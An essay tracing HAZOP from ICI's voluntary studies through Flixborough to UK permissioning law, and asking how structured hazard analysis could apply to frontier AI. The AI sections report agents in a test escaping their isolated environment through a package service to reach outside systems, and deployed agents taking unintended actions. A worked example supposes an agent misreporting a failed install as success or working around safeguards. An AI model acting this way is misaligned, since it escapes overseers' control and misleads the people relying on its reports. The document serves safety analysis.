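# From voluntary hazard studies to legal duty: UK process safety after Flixborough and compulsory hazard analysis of frontier AI

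## Hazard studies, Flixborough and frontier AI: the background

Process safety is the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous substances. One of its standard tools is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team goes through a plant's design piece by piece and looks for ways each piece could depart from its intended operation. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British chemical company, developed the method in the 1960s for its own use, and no law required it. Today, anyone who wants to open one of the most hazardous chemical sites in Great Britain must show the regulator in writing that they have identified the site's major accident hazards, and must wait for the regulator's conclusions before starting up. Companies commonly use a HAZOP to gather the evidence.

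The explosion at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, came between the two. It killed 28 workers in June 1974 and made the control of large chemical plants a higher political priority.

The companies that build the most capable AI models also study what could go wrong with them, mostly under policies that they wrote themselves. In the chemical industry, one firm's method for studying hazards became something that a regulator expects to see. How did that happen, and could the same happen to hazard analysis of AI models, so that a developer could not release a model until it had done the analysis and somebody outside the company had examined it? A major difference is that a chemical plant has drawings that record what each pipe and valve is for, while nobody has anything comparable for the inside of a large AI model.

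### From the phenol plant to the present regulations

HAZOP grew out of "critical examination", a technique that ICI managers used in the 1960s to question their own decisions. Flavell-While's profile *Trevor Kletz* describes how Ken Gee, a production manager, tried it on the design of a new phenol plant. Three people met three days a week for four months, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), or about fifty days in total. They found many hazards and operating problems that ICI would otherwise have missed. Kletz, the ICI safety adviser who later became the method's best-known advocate, is sometimes credited with inventing it, but by his own account he was too busy running existing plants at the time to take much interest.

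Other firms were working on similar problems. A working party of the Institution of Chemical Engineers later described the period in a glossary, Jones (1992), *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries*. In its account, the process industries of the early 1970s were building plants that ran harder and held more material, and they came to see that they could no longer rely on learning about safety from their mistakes. It also said that companies developed the new techniques mainly to help their own managers decide where to spend money and effort, rather than to convince outsiders.

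Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, points out that HAZOP was already a well-established part of designing new plant at ICI by 1974. The plant that exploded at Flixborough belonged to a different company, Nypro, whose staff had replaced a cracked reactor with a temporary pipe. The pipe failed on a Saturday afternoon and the escaping vapour ignited. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* records 28 deaths, 36 injuries on the site and 53 reported injuries outside it. (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, the UK safety regulator, which began work at the start of 1975.) The toll would have been higher on a weekday, because the main office block would have been occupied.

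The expert Advisory Committee on Major Hazards then spent most of a decade considering what to do about such sites. Williams, an HSE policy official, sets out the sequence in *Major Hazards*. The committee's first report proposed that the authorities should find out where the dangerous sites were, that operators should assess and control their hazards, and that planners and emergency services should prepare for the accidents that still happened. New rules in 1982 covered the first proposal. The UK planned to meet the second with a compulsory "hazard survey", but European legislation overtook this plan, and the duty came in 1984 as a requirement to produce a safety report.

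| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1963 | An ICI team examines the design of a new phenol plant, in what Kletz called the first recognisable HAZOP (some accounts say 1964) |
| 1974 | The Nypro works at Flixborough explodes on 1 June |
| 1976 | The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards publishes its first report |
| 1977 | The Chemical Industries Association, a trade body, publishes a HAZOP guide for the whole industry |
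| 1982 | Notification rules oblige operators to tell HSE about sites that hold listed substances above set quantities |
| 1984 | The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations (CIMAH) introduce the written safety report |
| 1999 | The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) replace CIMAH |
| 2015 | A new version of COMAH replaces the 1999 regulations on 1 June |

The 1977 guide encouraged the development of HAZOP outside ICI. According to a publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, HAZOP has since become many companies' preferred technique for finding hazards in new designs. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* dates the last change of regulations to 1 June 2015. That change brought British law into line with a revised European directive.

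After Flixborough, the law came to require operators to demonstrate that they had systematically identified the hazards, and HAZOP became an expected way to do this. Short accounts of this history often wrongly say that HAZOP itself became mandatory.

### Hazard and risk

In ordinary English "hazard" and "risk" are synonyms, and for years engineers often used them interchangeably too. The chemical engineers' working party wanted to end this. Its glossary defines a hazard as "a physical situation with a potential for human injury", or for damage to property or the environment. By this definition, a tank of liquefied chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks.

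That definition and the one in the *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* are written for physical hazards. For AI the word needs a wider sense: a source or state that can cause harm. One example is an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) running for days with access to live computer systems and without close supervision. This example is realistic. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. The operators had set the task and usually some rules, and the agents then worked for hours or days with little or no further human involvement.

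The working party defines risk as the likelihood that a specified undesired event will happen within a given period or in given circumstances, such as the chance that the chlorine tank fails this year and kills someone beyond the fence. The 2015 regulations define it in nearly the same way. The word "specified" accounts for severity, because an accident that kills one person and one that kills fifty are different events, each with its own likelihood.

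Ten tonnes of a toxic liquid in bulk storage is a greater hazard than one tonne, but if nobody is ever within range of a leak, there is no risk of injury. Similarly, a model that could help a person make a nerve agent is the same hazard on an isolated machine as on a public website, but the risk is very different.

Writing about AI tends to blur the distinction between hazard and risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, lists "CBRN risks" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) among the areas it covers. A chemical engineer trained on the glossary would call most of these hazards, and would ask for a likelihood before calling them risks. The working party worried that one person would call an installation high risk while another, using a different meaning, called it low risk, and the same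 confusion can easily arise in arguments about AI models.

### Studies, reports and cases

A hazard study is any organised examination of a design or operation to find what could go wrong. ICI's meetings about the phenol plant are an example, and HAZOP is one kind among several. Some kinds start from what the system is meant to do and look for departures from it. Others rely on checklists drawn from past experience. Jones's glossary describes these as adequate where a design is fairly standard and its main hazards are already well known, but a new and more capable AI model does not meet those conditions.

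A HAZOP meeting produces a list of actions for engineers, such as changing a valve, calculating a pressure or returning to a question later. The list is not itself an argument that the plant is safe. The operator makes that argument in the safety report, showing the regulator that it has identified and controlled its major accident hazards. The owner of a new chlorine works, for example, would describe the ways the chlorine could escape and the measures against each.

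"Safety case" is a more awkward term because its meaning has changed. Jones gives it as the old name for the safety report. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* now uses "safety case" for offshore oil and gas installations and "safety report" for onshore chemical sites. AI developers have borrowed a broader sense, in which a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a training run cannot do serious damage because the model has no route to the internet, and support each step of the argument with test results.

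In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) But it described full safety cases as an aspiration, and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed in. A safety case depends on knowing how the system behaves, and OpenAI concedes that it has to rebuild that knowledge with each generation of models.

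### Permission to start

Under permissioning, an activity may not start until the regulator has examined the evidence and responded. Its legal basis in the UK is the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which allows regulations to prohibit a specified activity without a licence, or the consent or approval of a specified authority. For example, a contractor needs a licence from HSE to strip asbestos.

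At the most hazardous chemical sites, the operator sends the regulator a safety report and may not begin operating until it has received the conclusions of the regulator's examination. Under the 2015 regulations, the operator of a new site must also wait for the regulator's conclusions before starting construction.

It is less obvious where the stops would go for AI. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, but each law defines the term in its own way. California's law, for example, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) to train, according to TensorFeed. Even a single company may use more than one definition. OpenAI notes that its legal framework depends on compute thresholds of this kind and that its internal policy does not.

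Deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside the company that developed it or outside. A developer's own staff may use a model for weeks or months before any customer does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that occurred during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Pre-deployment tests had not caught them, and staff suspended access while they built new tests and better monitoring. A rule that applied only at public release would have come too late to prevent these failures. A chemical plant has a fairly clear moment of start-up, after which dangerous material flows through the pipes, but a model can cause problems during training, during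 internal use or after release.

### Where frontier AI stands in December 2026

Developers mostly analyse the risks of their models under their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities a company tests for and which safeguards it then applies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists a timetable for testing and conditions for halting development among the frameworks' shared features. The final decision usually stays inside the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Some laws now add duties to publish. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, before deployment,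 a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose models under its AI Act. The UK has no frontier AI statute. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed what was missing, including statutory powers of access to models, safety evidence before release, controls on internal deployment and a power to stop. In October, Breese (2026) had reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

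## How a HAZOP works and how it left ICI

### From critical examination to a search for deviations

The phenol study of 1963 took ICI roughly 150 person-days. It started from critical examination, a technique from method study, the discipline in which managers question every step of a job to find a better way of doing it. Lihou's *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time* gives the questions as two ICI engineers, Elliott and Owen, presented them: what, how, when and where. They also recommended asking "why?" to provoke further thought.

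The phenol team put this habit to a new use. According to SCI, they looked for ways the process could deviate and considered what each deviation might lead to. Where a manager might ask why a pump is there, to see whether the plant can do without it, an engineer might find a hazard by asking what happens when the pump stops.

Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, accepts that the ideas behind the method began with the phenol plant, but dates the method itself from 1968, when Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial of the full procedure on a boiler plant at one of ICI's olefines units. Crawley calls them the real instigators. In this account, the pressure on ICI was commercial, because it was building much larger plants than before and some worked badly. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned another within six months of its first start-up.

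Both accounts can be right, because a team can search one design for deviations at length without having a procedure that another team can repeat on a different plant. Both rely on the same memoir by Kletz, who took little interest in the phenol study at the time, so the evidence for either date is fairly thin. For the later history 1968 probably matters more, since ICI could hardly have taught outsiders something that existed only as one team's four months of meetings. Some later writers give dates that are too late. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, by Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, puts the origin in the mid-1970s, but H. G. Lawley of ICI had published a paper on the method by April 1974.

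### The procedure

A HAZOP team works from the piping and instrumentation diagrams, which are drawings of a plant's pipes, valves, pumps and instruments and the connections between them. The team proceeds as follows:

1. Choose one section of a drawing, usually a length of pipe in which pressure, temperature and so on should stay the same. Engineers call this a node.
2. State the design intent of the section, with figures: what should flow, from where to where, how fast and at what temperature.
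3. Take a parameter, such as flow or pressure, and apply a guide word to it. NO applied to flow gives "no flow". Skip any combination that means nothing for this section.
4. Look for realistic causes. They may lie in the equipment, in the written instructions, in what people do, or in outside events such as a flood.
5. Work out the consequences as though the plant's protective systems did not exist.
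6. Check which safeguards the design already has.
7. If they look inadequate, or if nobody in the room knows, record an action and the name of the person who must deal with it.

When the team has run out of parameters and guide words, the leader marks the section with a highlighter and moves on. ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.96*, which Kletz's safety group sent out in February 1977, described the method more simply. Its first question was "Could there be more flow than normal?", and the others were about the cause, the consequences and how to prevent it.

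According to the same newsletter, ICI preferred this to a checklist because people using a checklist miss any hazard that is not on it. The list therefore grows until it is so long that nobody wants to use it. Hope, Bjordal and colleagues (1982) added that a long list can mislead its users into believing they have covered everything, in *Methodologies for hazard analysis and risk assessment*, a report for the European oil industry. A HAZOP team needs only a handful of guide words, because it can use each one to ask a different question at each pipe.

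NO means that the plant achieves none of the intention. MORE and LESS are changes of quantity. REVERSE is the logical opposite of the intention, and OTHER THAN is a complete substitution, such as the wrong liquid in the pipe. PART OF means that the plant achieves only some of the intention, and AS WELL AS means that something extra happens, such as an impurity coming along with the product. Mocellin and colleagues also list EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER for operations that depend on timing. Some combinations need interpretation. In a University of Idaho textbook, "no pressure" means a vacuum and "more reaction" means a runaway reaction.

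### An example: the feed to a reactor

Take an invented plant, much simpler than a real one. A pump draws liquid B from a storage tank and sends it through a control valve into a reactor. There it reacts with liquid A, which arrives by another pipe, and gives off heat that cooling water carries away. The design intent for the line is to deliver B, and nothing else, from the tank to the reactor at 2 tonnes an hour and 20 °C. A team applying five guide words to the flow might fill in its worksheet like this:

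| Guide word | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | The pump trips | Unreacted A passes into the next vessel | Low-flow alarm | Check whether operators have time to stop A after the alarm (process engineer) |
| MORE | The control valve sticks open | The reaction gives off more heat than the cooling water can remove, and pressure rises | High-temperature trip, which closes the control valve | Assess the need for a separate shut-off valve (instrument engineer) |
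| LESS | Dirt partly blocks a filter | The product is off specification | Routine sampling | Verify how often staff clean the filter (plant manager) |
| REVERSE | The pump stops while the reactor is under pressure | The reactor's contents flow back into the tank and react with B there | One non-return valve | Add the valve to the inspection register and consider a second one of a different type (mechanical engineer) |
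| OTHER THAN | A road tanker delivers the wrong liquid | An unknown reaction takes place in the reactor | Delivery paperwork | Assess a test of each load before unloading (operations manager) |

The safeguard in the MORE row is a trip that closes the control valve, so it cannot work when the trouble is caused by that valve sticking. Someone glancing at the drawing might miss this, but the team are more likely to notice it if they first work out what would happen with no trip at all.

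The REVERSE row resembles a real accident. The ICI newsletter described a plant at another company where a non-return valve failed and, when a pump stopped, gas at 25 bar flowed back up a liquid line. The pump and its motor spun backwards at high speed, which wrecked the motor. ICI advised inspecting such valves regularly where a failure could be serious, and considering two in series, preferably of different types so that the same fault would not disable both.

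A real team would go on to pressure, temperature and the other parameters, and then to the next pipe. In the teaching notes *Identification of Hazards*, Crawley allows two to three hours for each major piece of equipment, such as a pump or a vessel, and advises no more than six hours of study a day. Only about a fifth of the points a team raises need action, and some of those become notes in the operating instructions.

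Most of the actions in the table begin with "check", "verify" or "assess". This is typical, because a HAZOP is an audit of a design and the team has no authority to change it. The team also stops finding problems once it starts solving them. ICI kept the two jobs apart, at least on paper, by using HAZOPs to identify hazards and a separate "hazard analysis" to decide what to do about the difficult ones. The analysis sometimes involved estimating how often an accident would happen and comparing that frequency with a target.

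Practitioners disagree about how much of this assessment belongs in the meeting. Crawley would do it afterwards, because a team that does it in the meeting loses momentum and may start to argue. Lihou had teams rate the severity of each consequence during the meeting, on a scale from 0 to 4. A consequence with severity S should happen less than once in 10^S years, which means less than once in ten years for severity 1 and less than once in 10,000 years for severity 4. On Lihou's scale for offshore platforms, severity 3 includes a single death and severity 4 several deaths. Lihou normally expected follow-up calculations for any severity above 2. The ratings take time, but the person who receives an action can see from them how good the answer has to be.

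### The people and the documents

Mocellin and colleagues insist that every HAZOP team include the viewpoints of both the designer and the user. The designer knows what each part is for, while the user knows how people run the equipment, which may not be how the designer imagined it. The team also includes whichever specialists the plant needs, such as chemists, instrument engineers and maintenance staff. A facilitator leads the discussion and a scribe fills in the worksheet.

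According to Crawley, a facilitator who has seen the same hazard on another plant should not name it, because the team would lose its motivation to search. The facilitator asks questions instead, and "What would happen if the pump were to stop?" usually gets more out of people than repeating "no flow". The facilitator should also notice when someone shakes their head slightly at a colleague's statement but doesn't speak up, and draw that person in. Mental fatigue can hit a team within five minutes, and then the only remedy is to stop, even halfway through a section.

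The team needs up-to-date drawings, equipment specifications, a list of the materials of construction, figures for the mass and energy that enter and leave each part, and any operating instructions already written. Simply comparing these documents can reveal a hazard. On one oil platform, Lihou's team found two valves in a line where the operating instructions mentioned only one. They concluded that operators probably left the other open all the time, so a single mistake with the first could release hot oil onto someone.

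A HAZOP team will also miss a hazard if the drawings do not show it and nobody in the room knows about it. Crawley describes a drain with a non-return valve whose spring was so strong that the liquid could not push it open. The HAZOP missed this because the symbol on the drawing did not show the style of valve.

### Why HAZOP comes third of six

ICI did not expect one study to find every hazard, so around 1970 it developed a sequence of six, each for a different stage of a project. *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, credits the sequence to a team in ICI's Mond Division, where David Lowe was Kletz's counterpart.

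| Study | Stage of the project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concept | Find any problem serious enough to end the project |
| 2 | Process design, before the company commits the money | Analyse the major hazards and design in protection |
| 3 | Detailed design | Examine the drawings line by line, using HAZOP |
| 4 | Construction | Confirm that the builders have followed the design |
| 5 | Before start-up | Confirm that the equipment, instructions and training are ready |
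| 6 | About a year after start-up | Record what went well and badly, for future designs |

Engineers have since added a study 0, on choosing a safer process to begin with, and a study 7, on demolition. Each study has an end point that lets the project move on. Completing study 3, for example, allows construction to start. ICI therefore had a series of stopping points in its projects before any law imposed one, although the company itself decided when to pass them.

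HAZOP comes at study 3 because a team cannot examine what happens when a valve closes until the design includes that valve. Rausand (2005) calls the timing a compromise, since a HAZOP needs a fairly complete design and changes are harder to make by then. They are still cheaper than they will be later, so Hope and colleagues favoured using systematic methods before construction begins. But Lihou warned that when a HAZOP finds a fault in the basic concept, the cost of starting again often limits what anyone can do about it.

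ICI's Australian subsidiary provides an example of a decision that should come before a HAZOP. In the 1970s its factory at Villawood, near Sydney, made a worming drug for livestock using ethylene imine, which causes cancer in humans. The company developed a safer process that started from a different raw material, approved the money in 1975, and then held a HAZOP on the design of the new plant. A HAZOP of the old process might have found many ways for ethylene imine to escape, but it would have been a poor tool for eliminating the chemical.

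For smaller projects, Lihou proposed holding an early "conceptual HAZOP" before the detailed drawings existed. The team questions what each major item is for and leaves the pipework until later. A chlorination unit in a waterworks, for example, has to kill bacteria and leave enough chlorine in the water to deal with later contamination. Two possible deviations are bacteria in the reservoir and too much chlorine at the customer's tap. The team can judge how serious each would be from a clear statement of the unit's purpose, but it needs the drawings to trace either one to a particular valve or pump.

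### How the method spread

Lawley's paper, "Operability Studies and Hazard Analysis", appeared in the American journal *Chemical Engineering Progress* in April 1974, so ICI had started to publish the method two months before Flixborough made the whole industry anxious. Later that year the Institution of Chemical Engineers ran the first HAZOP course outside ICI, with ICI staff as tutors. SCI notes that the course came shortly after the explosion and was fully booked. The accident probably accounted for much of the demand, but the course could run so soon only because ICI already had a working method and people who could teach it.

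The Chemical Industries Association's guide followed in 1977. Lihou traces it to a report by two ICI Pharmaceuticals engineers, Knowlton and Shipley, so the industry's first common text was largely ICI's own. ICI had devised HAZOP for large plants that run continuously, but many firms make chemicals in batches, where the danger often comes from mistiming or skipping a step. Knowlton and Shipley's 1976 report dealt particularly with small-scale and batch plants, which must have made the method useful to far more companies.

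Kletz's monthly newsletter spread the idea further. He sent the first issue to about 30 colleagues in 1968. According to *Accidents of the Next 15 Years* (Kletz, 2008), by the mid-1970s about 2,500 copies went to all parts of ICI, other oil and chemical companies, academics and regulators. The February 1977 issue, with its four simple questions, also listed papers for readers who wanted to learn the technique.

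The Institution's history describes how HAZOP reached Australia. The Villawood team had no experienced leader and worked from written guidance that Kletz had circulated, meeting two days a week for nine months. Volker Maier, the process chemist, recalled that the original plant had taken more than three months to start up and had needed many changes, whereas the new section worked well from the first day. ICI Australia then spent about a year on a HAZOP of a polypropylene plant, which started up without process problems. An American company that had bought the same design package decided against a HAZOP, and its plant started up 18 months late.

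These are the recollections of people who believed in the method, and neither comparison is a fair test. Villawood had a new process as well as a new study, and a plant can be 18 months late for many reasons. But the stories help explain why companies adopted HAZOP when no law required it. The O in HAZOP stands for operability, and a study that prevents a fire may also prevent a bad start-up. Managers who doubted they would ever have a major accident could still see the value of making saleable product on the first day.

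Contracts also spread the method. When ICI Australia hired the German firm Linde to design and build an olefines plant in 1980, the contract required HAZOP studies. A supplier who wanted the work had to learn the technique, and could then use it for other customers. The offshore oil and gas industry had adopted HAZOP by the end of the 1970s.

HAZOP became part of an engineer's ordinary education. Kletz published the first book on the subject in 1983. Crawley's *Safety and Loss Prevention*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Strathclyde, gives students a template for using hazard studies in their final-year design project. The international standard IEC 61882 came out in 2001 and was revised in 2016. It covers how to prepare a HAZOP, run the sessions, document the results and follow them up. The method was already decades old by 2001, and the standard mostly settled what a customer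 or regulator could mean by "HAZOP".

### Why ICI shared it, and what outsiders could check

In *Safety Newsletter Introduction*, Kletz gives four reasons why ICI let him send reports of its accidents around the world. Most of what he says applies equally well to ICI teaching HAZOP to its competitors. He thought anyone with information that could prevent an accident had a moral duty to pass it on. ICI also received useful information from other companies in return. The public saw the chemical industry as a single entity, so a disaster at any company hurt them all. Finally, ICI spent a lot of money on safety, and telling its competitors what it did encouraged them to spend as much.

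The last reason is commercial self-interest. A company that pays for long studies is at a disadvantage against competitors that do not, unless the studies save as much money as they cost. Persuasion could narrow that gap only among companies willing to listen. A legal duty would also apply to the others, although Kletz did not draw that conclusion.

HAZOP was also easy to share, because ICI could pass on the guide words and the order of questions without revealing how it made phenol. Kletz similarly protected the companies in his newsletters by leaving out where each accident had happened. He also helped set up an international study group on hydrocarbon oxidation, the type of process Nypro ran at Flixborough. SHP's *Professor Trevor Kletz safety pioneer* calls such open cooperation a major breakthrough.

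A newcomer can learn the guide words in minutes, although Crawley thinks the technique is hard to teach without doing a real study. The fixed order matters more for outsiders, because it produces a written record. Every action has a reference number and an owner. Lihou's computer program printed a separate sheet for each action, with a date for the reply and a space for what the owner had done. The NSW Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* (2023), from the Australian state where Villawood stands, sets out what a HAZOP report should contain, including the names of the team, the guide words, the main findings and the resulting actions. An official who has never seen the plant can use such a report to check whether anyone from operations attended, whether the team covered every drawing and whether the owners have closed their actions.

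Checking whether the team thought properly is much harder. Crawley recalls that in the 1980s many leaders had only a few days' experience and read out parameters and guide words in a staccato manner, while a secretary with no technical knowledge sometimes wrote down the replies. Some teams applied every guide word to every parameter, even when the result was meaningless. Some companies felt that once they had held the meetings they did not need to finish the write-up or follow the actions through. Mocellin and colleagues criticise the formal structure for giving people a false sense that the analysis is complete. An outsider with only the worksheets might struggle to tell such a study from a good one.

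## Structured hazard analysis of a frontier model

A HAZOP report records which questions a team asked about each part of a plant. AI developers also publish long documents about the dangers of their models, but these mostly cover how the developer measures and controls dangers it has already identified. They contain much less about how it identified them.

### What developers do now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. METR puts capability thresholds first among the features these frameworks share. A capability threshold is an ability a model might develop, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, that would make the company's usual precautions inadequate.

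Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a typical procedure. Staff choose the areas where they think severe harm is most likely: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or undermine human control. In each area they identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and set a threshold at the minimum abilities it would need to do so. They then test new models against those paths to harm. A slightly lower "alert threshold" flags models that may cross the main one before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the main threshold, staff add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, and an internal body must find the risk acceptable before general release.

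OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI states that a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In September 2026, Astra became the first model rated Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by then because an unreleased model had got into outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

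In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described what the company does at each stage of a model's life. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own. Once staff start to use the model for real work, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

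Anthropic puts more weight on written argument. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report sets out the threat models (the specific ways a model might cause a catastrophe), the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. In the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August, the section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, which gives it the form of a safety case.

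The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research, and it is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of that automation. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by 9, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but a chemical company can settle most questions of this kind by weighing the substances it stores.

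These commitments can still have large effects. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up.

### How hazards get onto the list

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as safe enough to release, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. This reasoning works only if the thresholds cover all the important paths to harm. If staff never thought of a path, they have no threshold or test for it, and the model passes. ICI made the same complaint about checklists in 1977.

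*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the frameworks of the time mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius argues that without such a method, nobody can be highly confident that they have noticed every significant risk. That is slightly too strong, since a good workshop might happen to find them all, but nobody outside the workshop could tell whether it had.

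The 2026 documents change little. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its assessments include "systematic risk identification". Its current framework has a section on this, listing what staff take into account: the model's characteristics and abilities, the company's own lists of risk types, its experts and outside research. These inputs are sensible, but the section gives no order of questions and no way to tell when the search is finished.

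Anthropic now requires each risk report to state the criteria for choosing which threat models to assess, which is an improvement because readers can dispute them. The August report also makes "Threat modeling is sufficient" one of its eight claims, and defends it in about two pages, compared with about nine on whether models have strong covert abilities. But criteria for choosing among threats are useful only after someone has listed the threats.

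OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026). The November account adds reviews and layers of defence, but again gives no procedure for finding hazards outside the list. Any of the three companies may use a stricter method in private. If so, they could publish it without giving away trade secrets, as ICI did with HAZOP.

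An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what a list of dangerous abilities can miss. 日本時事新聞 describes how agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages to research jobs, used it to communicate with other agents that should have been out of reach, and reached the internet through it. OpenAI was testing the model for hacking ability, so that ability can hardly have been a surprise. To find this route beforehand, someone would have had to ask what the package service might carry as well as packages, which is a much easier question to think of afterwards. AS WELL AS is one of ICI's original guide words.

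### Software updates at a water utility

The package service was not part of the model. Analysts study the model to establish what it can do and how it tends to behave, and they also study the system of accounts, machines, checks and people around it. Much of the work on the system requires no knowledge of what happens inside the model.

A hypothetical water utility uses an AI agent to update the control computers that run its pumps and add chlorine to the water. An engineer tests each update and puts it on an approved list, and the agent installs it. The design intent might read, "Install each update on the approved list, and nothing else, at one pumping station at a time, between 2 and 4 a.m., and leave the station running the new version." A HAZOP team could apply five guide words to this statement.

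| Guide word and deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO: the agent does not install the update | The installer fails and the agent misreads the error as success | A known security flaw stays open while staff believe it is closed | The agent's own report | Have a separate program read the version number on each computer (control engineer) |
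| MORE: the agent updates every station at once | It is running late and tries to finish by 4 a.m. | All the pumps stop together and pressure falls across the town | Water stored in a reservoir | Give the agent a password for one station at a time (IT manager) |
| EARLY: the agent installs the update before the station is ready | An engineer puts the update on the list before finishing the tests | An untested update stops the chlorine pump | Low-chlorine alarm | Make the list refuse any update without a test certificate (control engineer) |
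| REVERSE: the agent removes an update | A fault appears and the agent restores last month's backup to clear it | The old flaw returns, and so does last month's chlorine setting | Change log | Require an operator's consent to any restoration, and check the settings afterwards (operations manager) |
| OTHER THAN: the agent installs something else | An attacker has replaced the file on the supplier's website | The attacker can control the pumps and the chlorine | The supplier's digital signature | Verify that the station's computer checks the signature itself and does not rely on the agent (IT manager) |

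In the NO row, the only safeguard is a report from the agent that made the mistake. The trip in the reactor example had the same weakness because it relied on the faulty valve.

In the REVERSE row, the agent finds a fault and, trying to help, uses an available method to clear it. Equipment in a chemical plant can fail in surprising ways, but an agent, unlike equipment, might look for a way around whatever blocks it. The team should therefore also ask what the agent could do to each safeguard or with it. If the agent can write to the approved list, for instance, the list provides very little protection. In the MORE row, an instruction to update one station at a time would be weaker than a password that works at only one station, because the agent could ignore or misunderstand the instruction.

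The table does not show how likely the agent is to do any of these things. The utility needs evidence about the model to estimate that, and only the developer can collect most of it. The developer, however, may not know whether the utility's reservoir holds six hours of water or sixty. Neither can do the whole analysis alone, and a general-purpose model has too many users for its developer to hold a meeting about each one. The developer could analyse a few typical uses, publish the limits within which its evidence holds, and leave water utilities to study their own systems.

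### STPA

A HAZOP follows the parts of a design. STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) follows the commands that keep a system safe, whether people or programs give them. Mylius describes four steps, which the water utility could apply as follows:

1. Name the losses that nobody will accept and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that customers fall ill, and one hazard is that water leaves the works with too little chlorine.
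2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what information comes back. The engineer approves updates, the agent installs them and the station's computer sets the chlorine. An operator can stop the agent or switch the station to manual control. Alarms, readings and the agent's reports come back.
3. Take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. It may be missing when the system needs it, it may be wrong in itself, it may come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it may last too long or not long enough.
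4. Work out the loss scenarios, meaning the reasons why someone might give an unsafe command or why a good command might have no effect.

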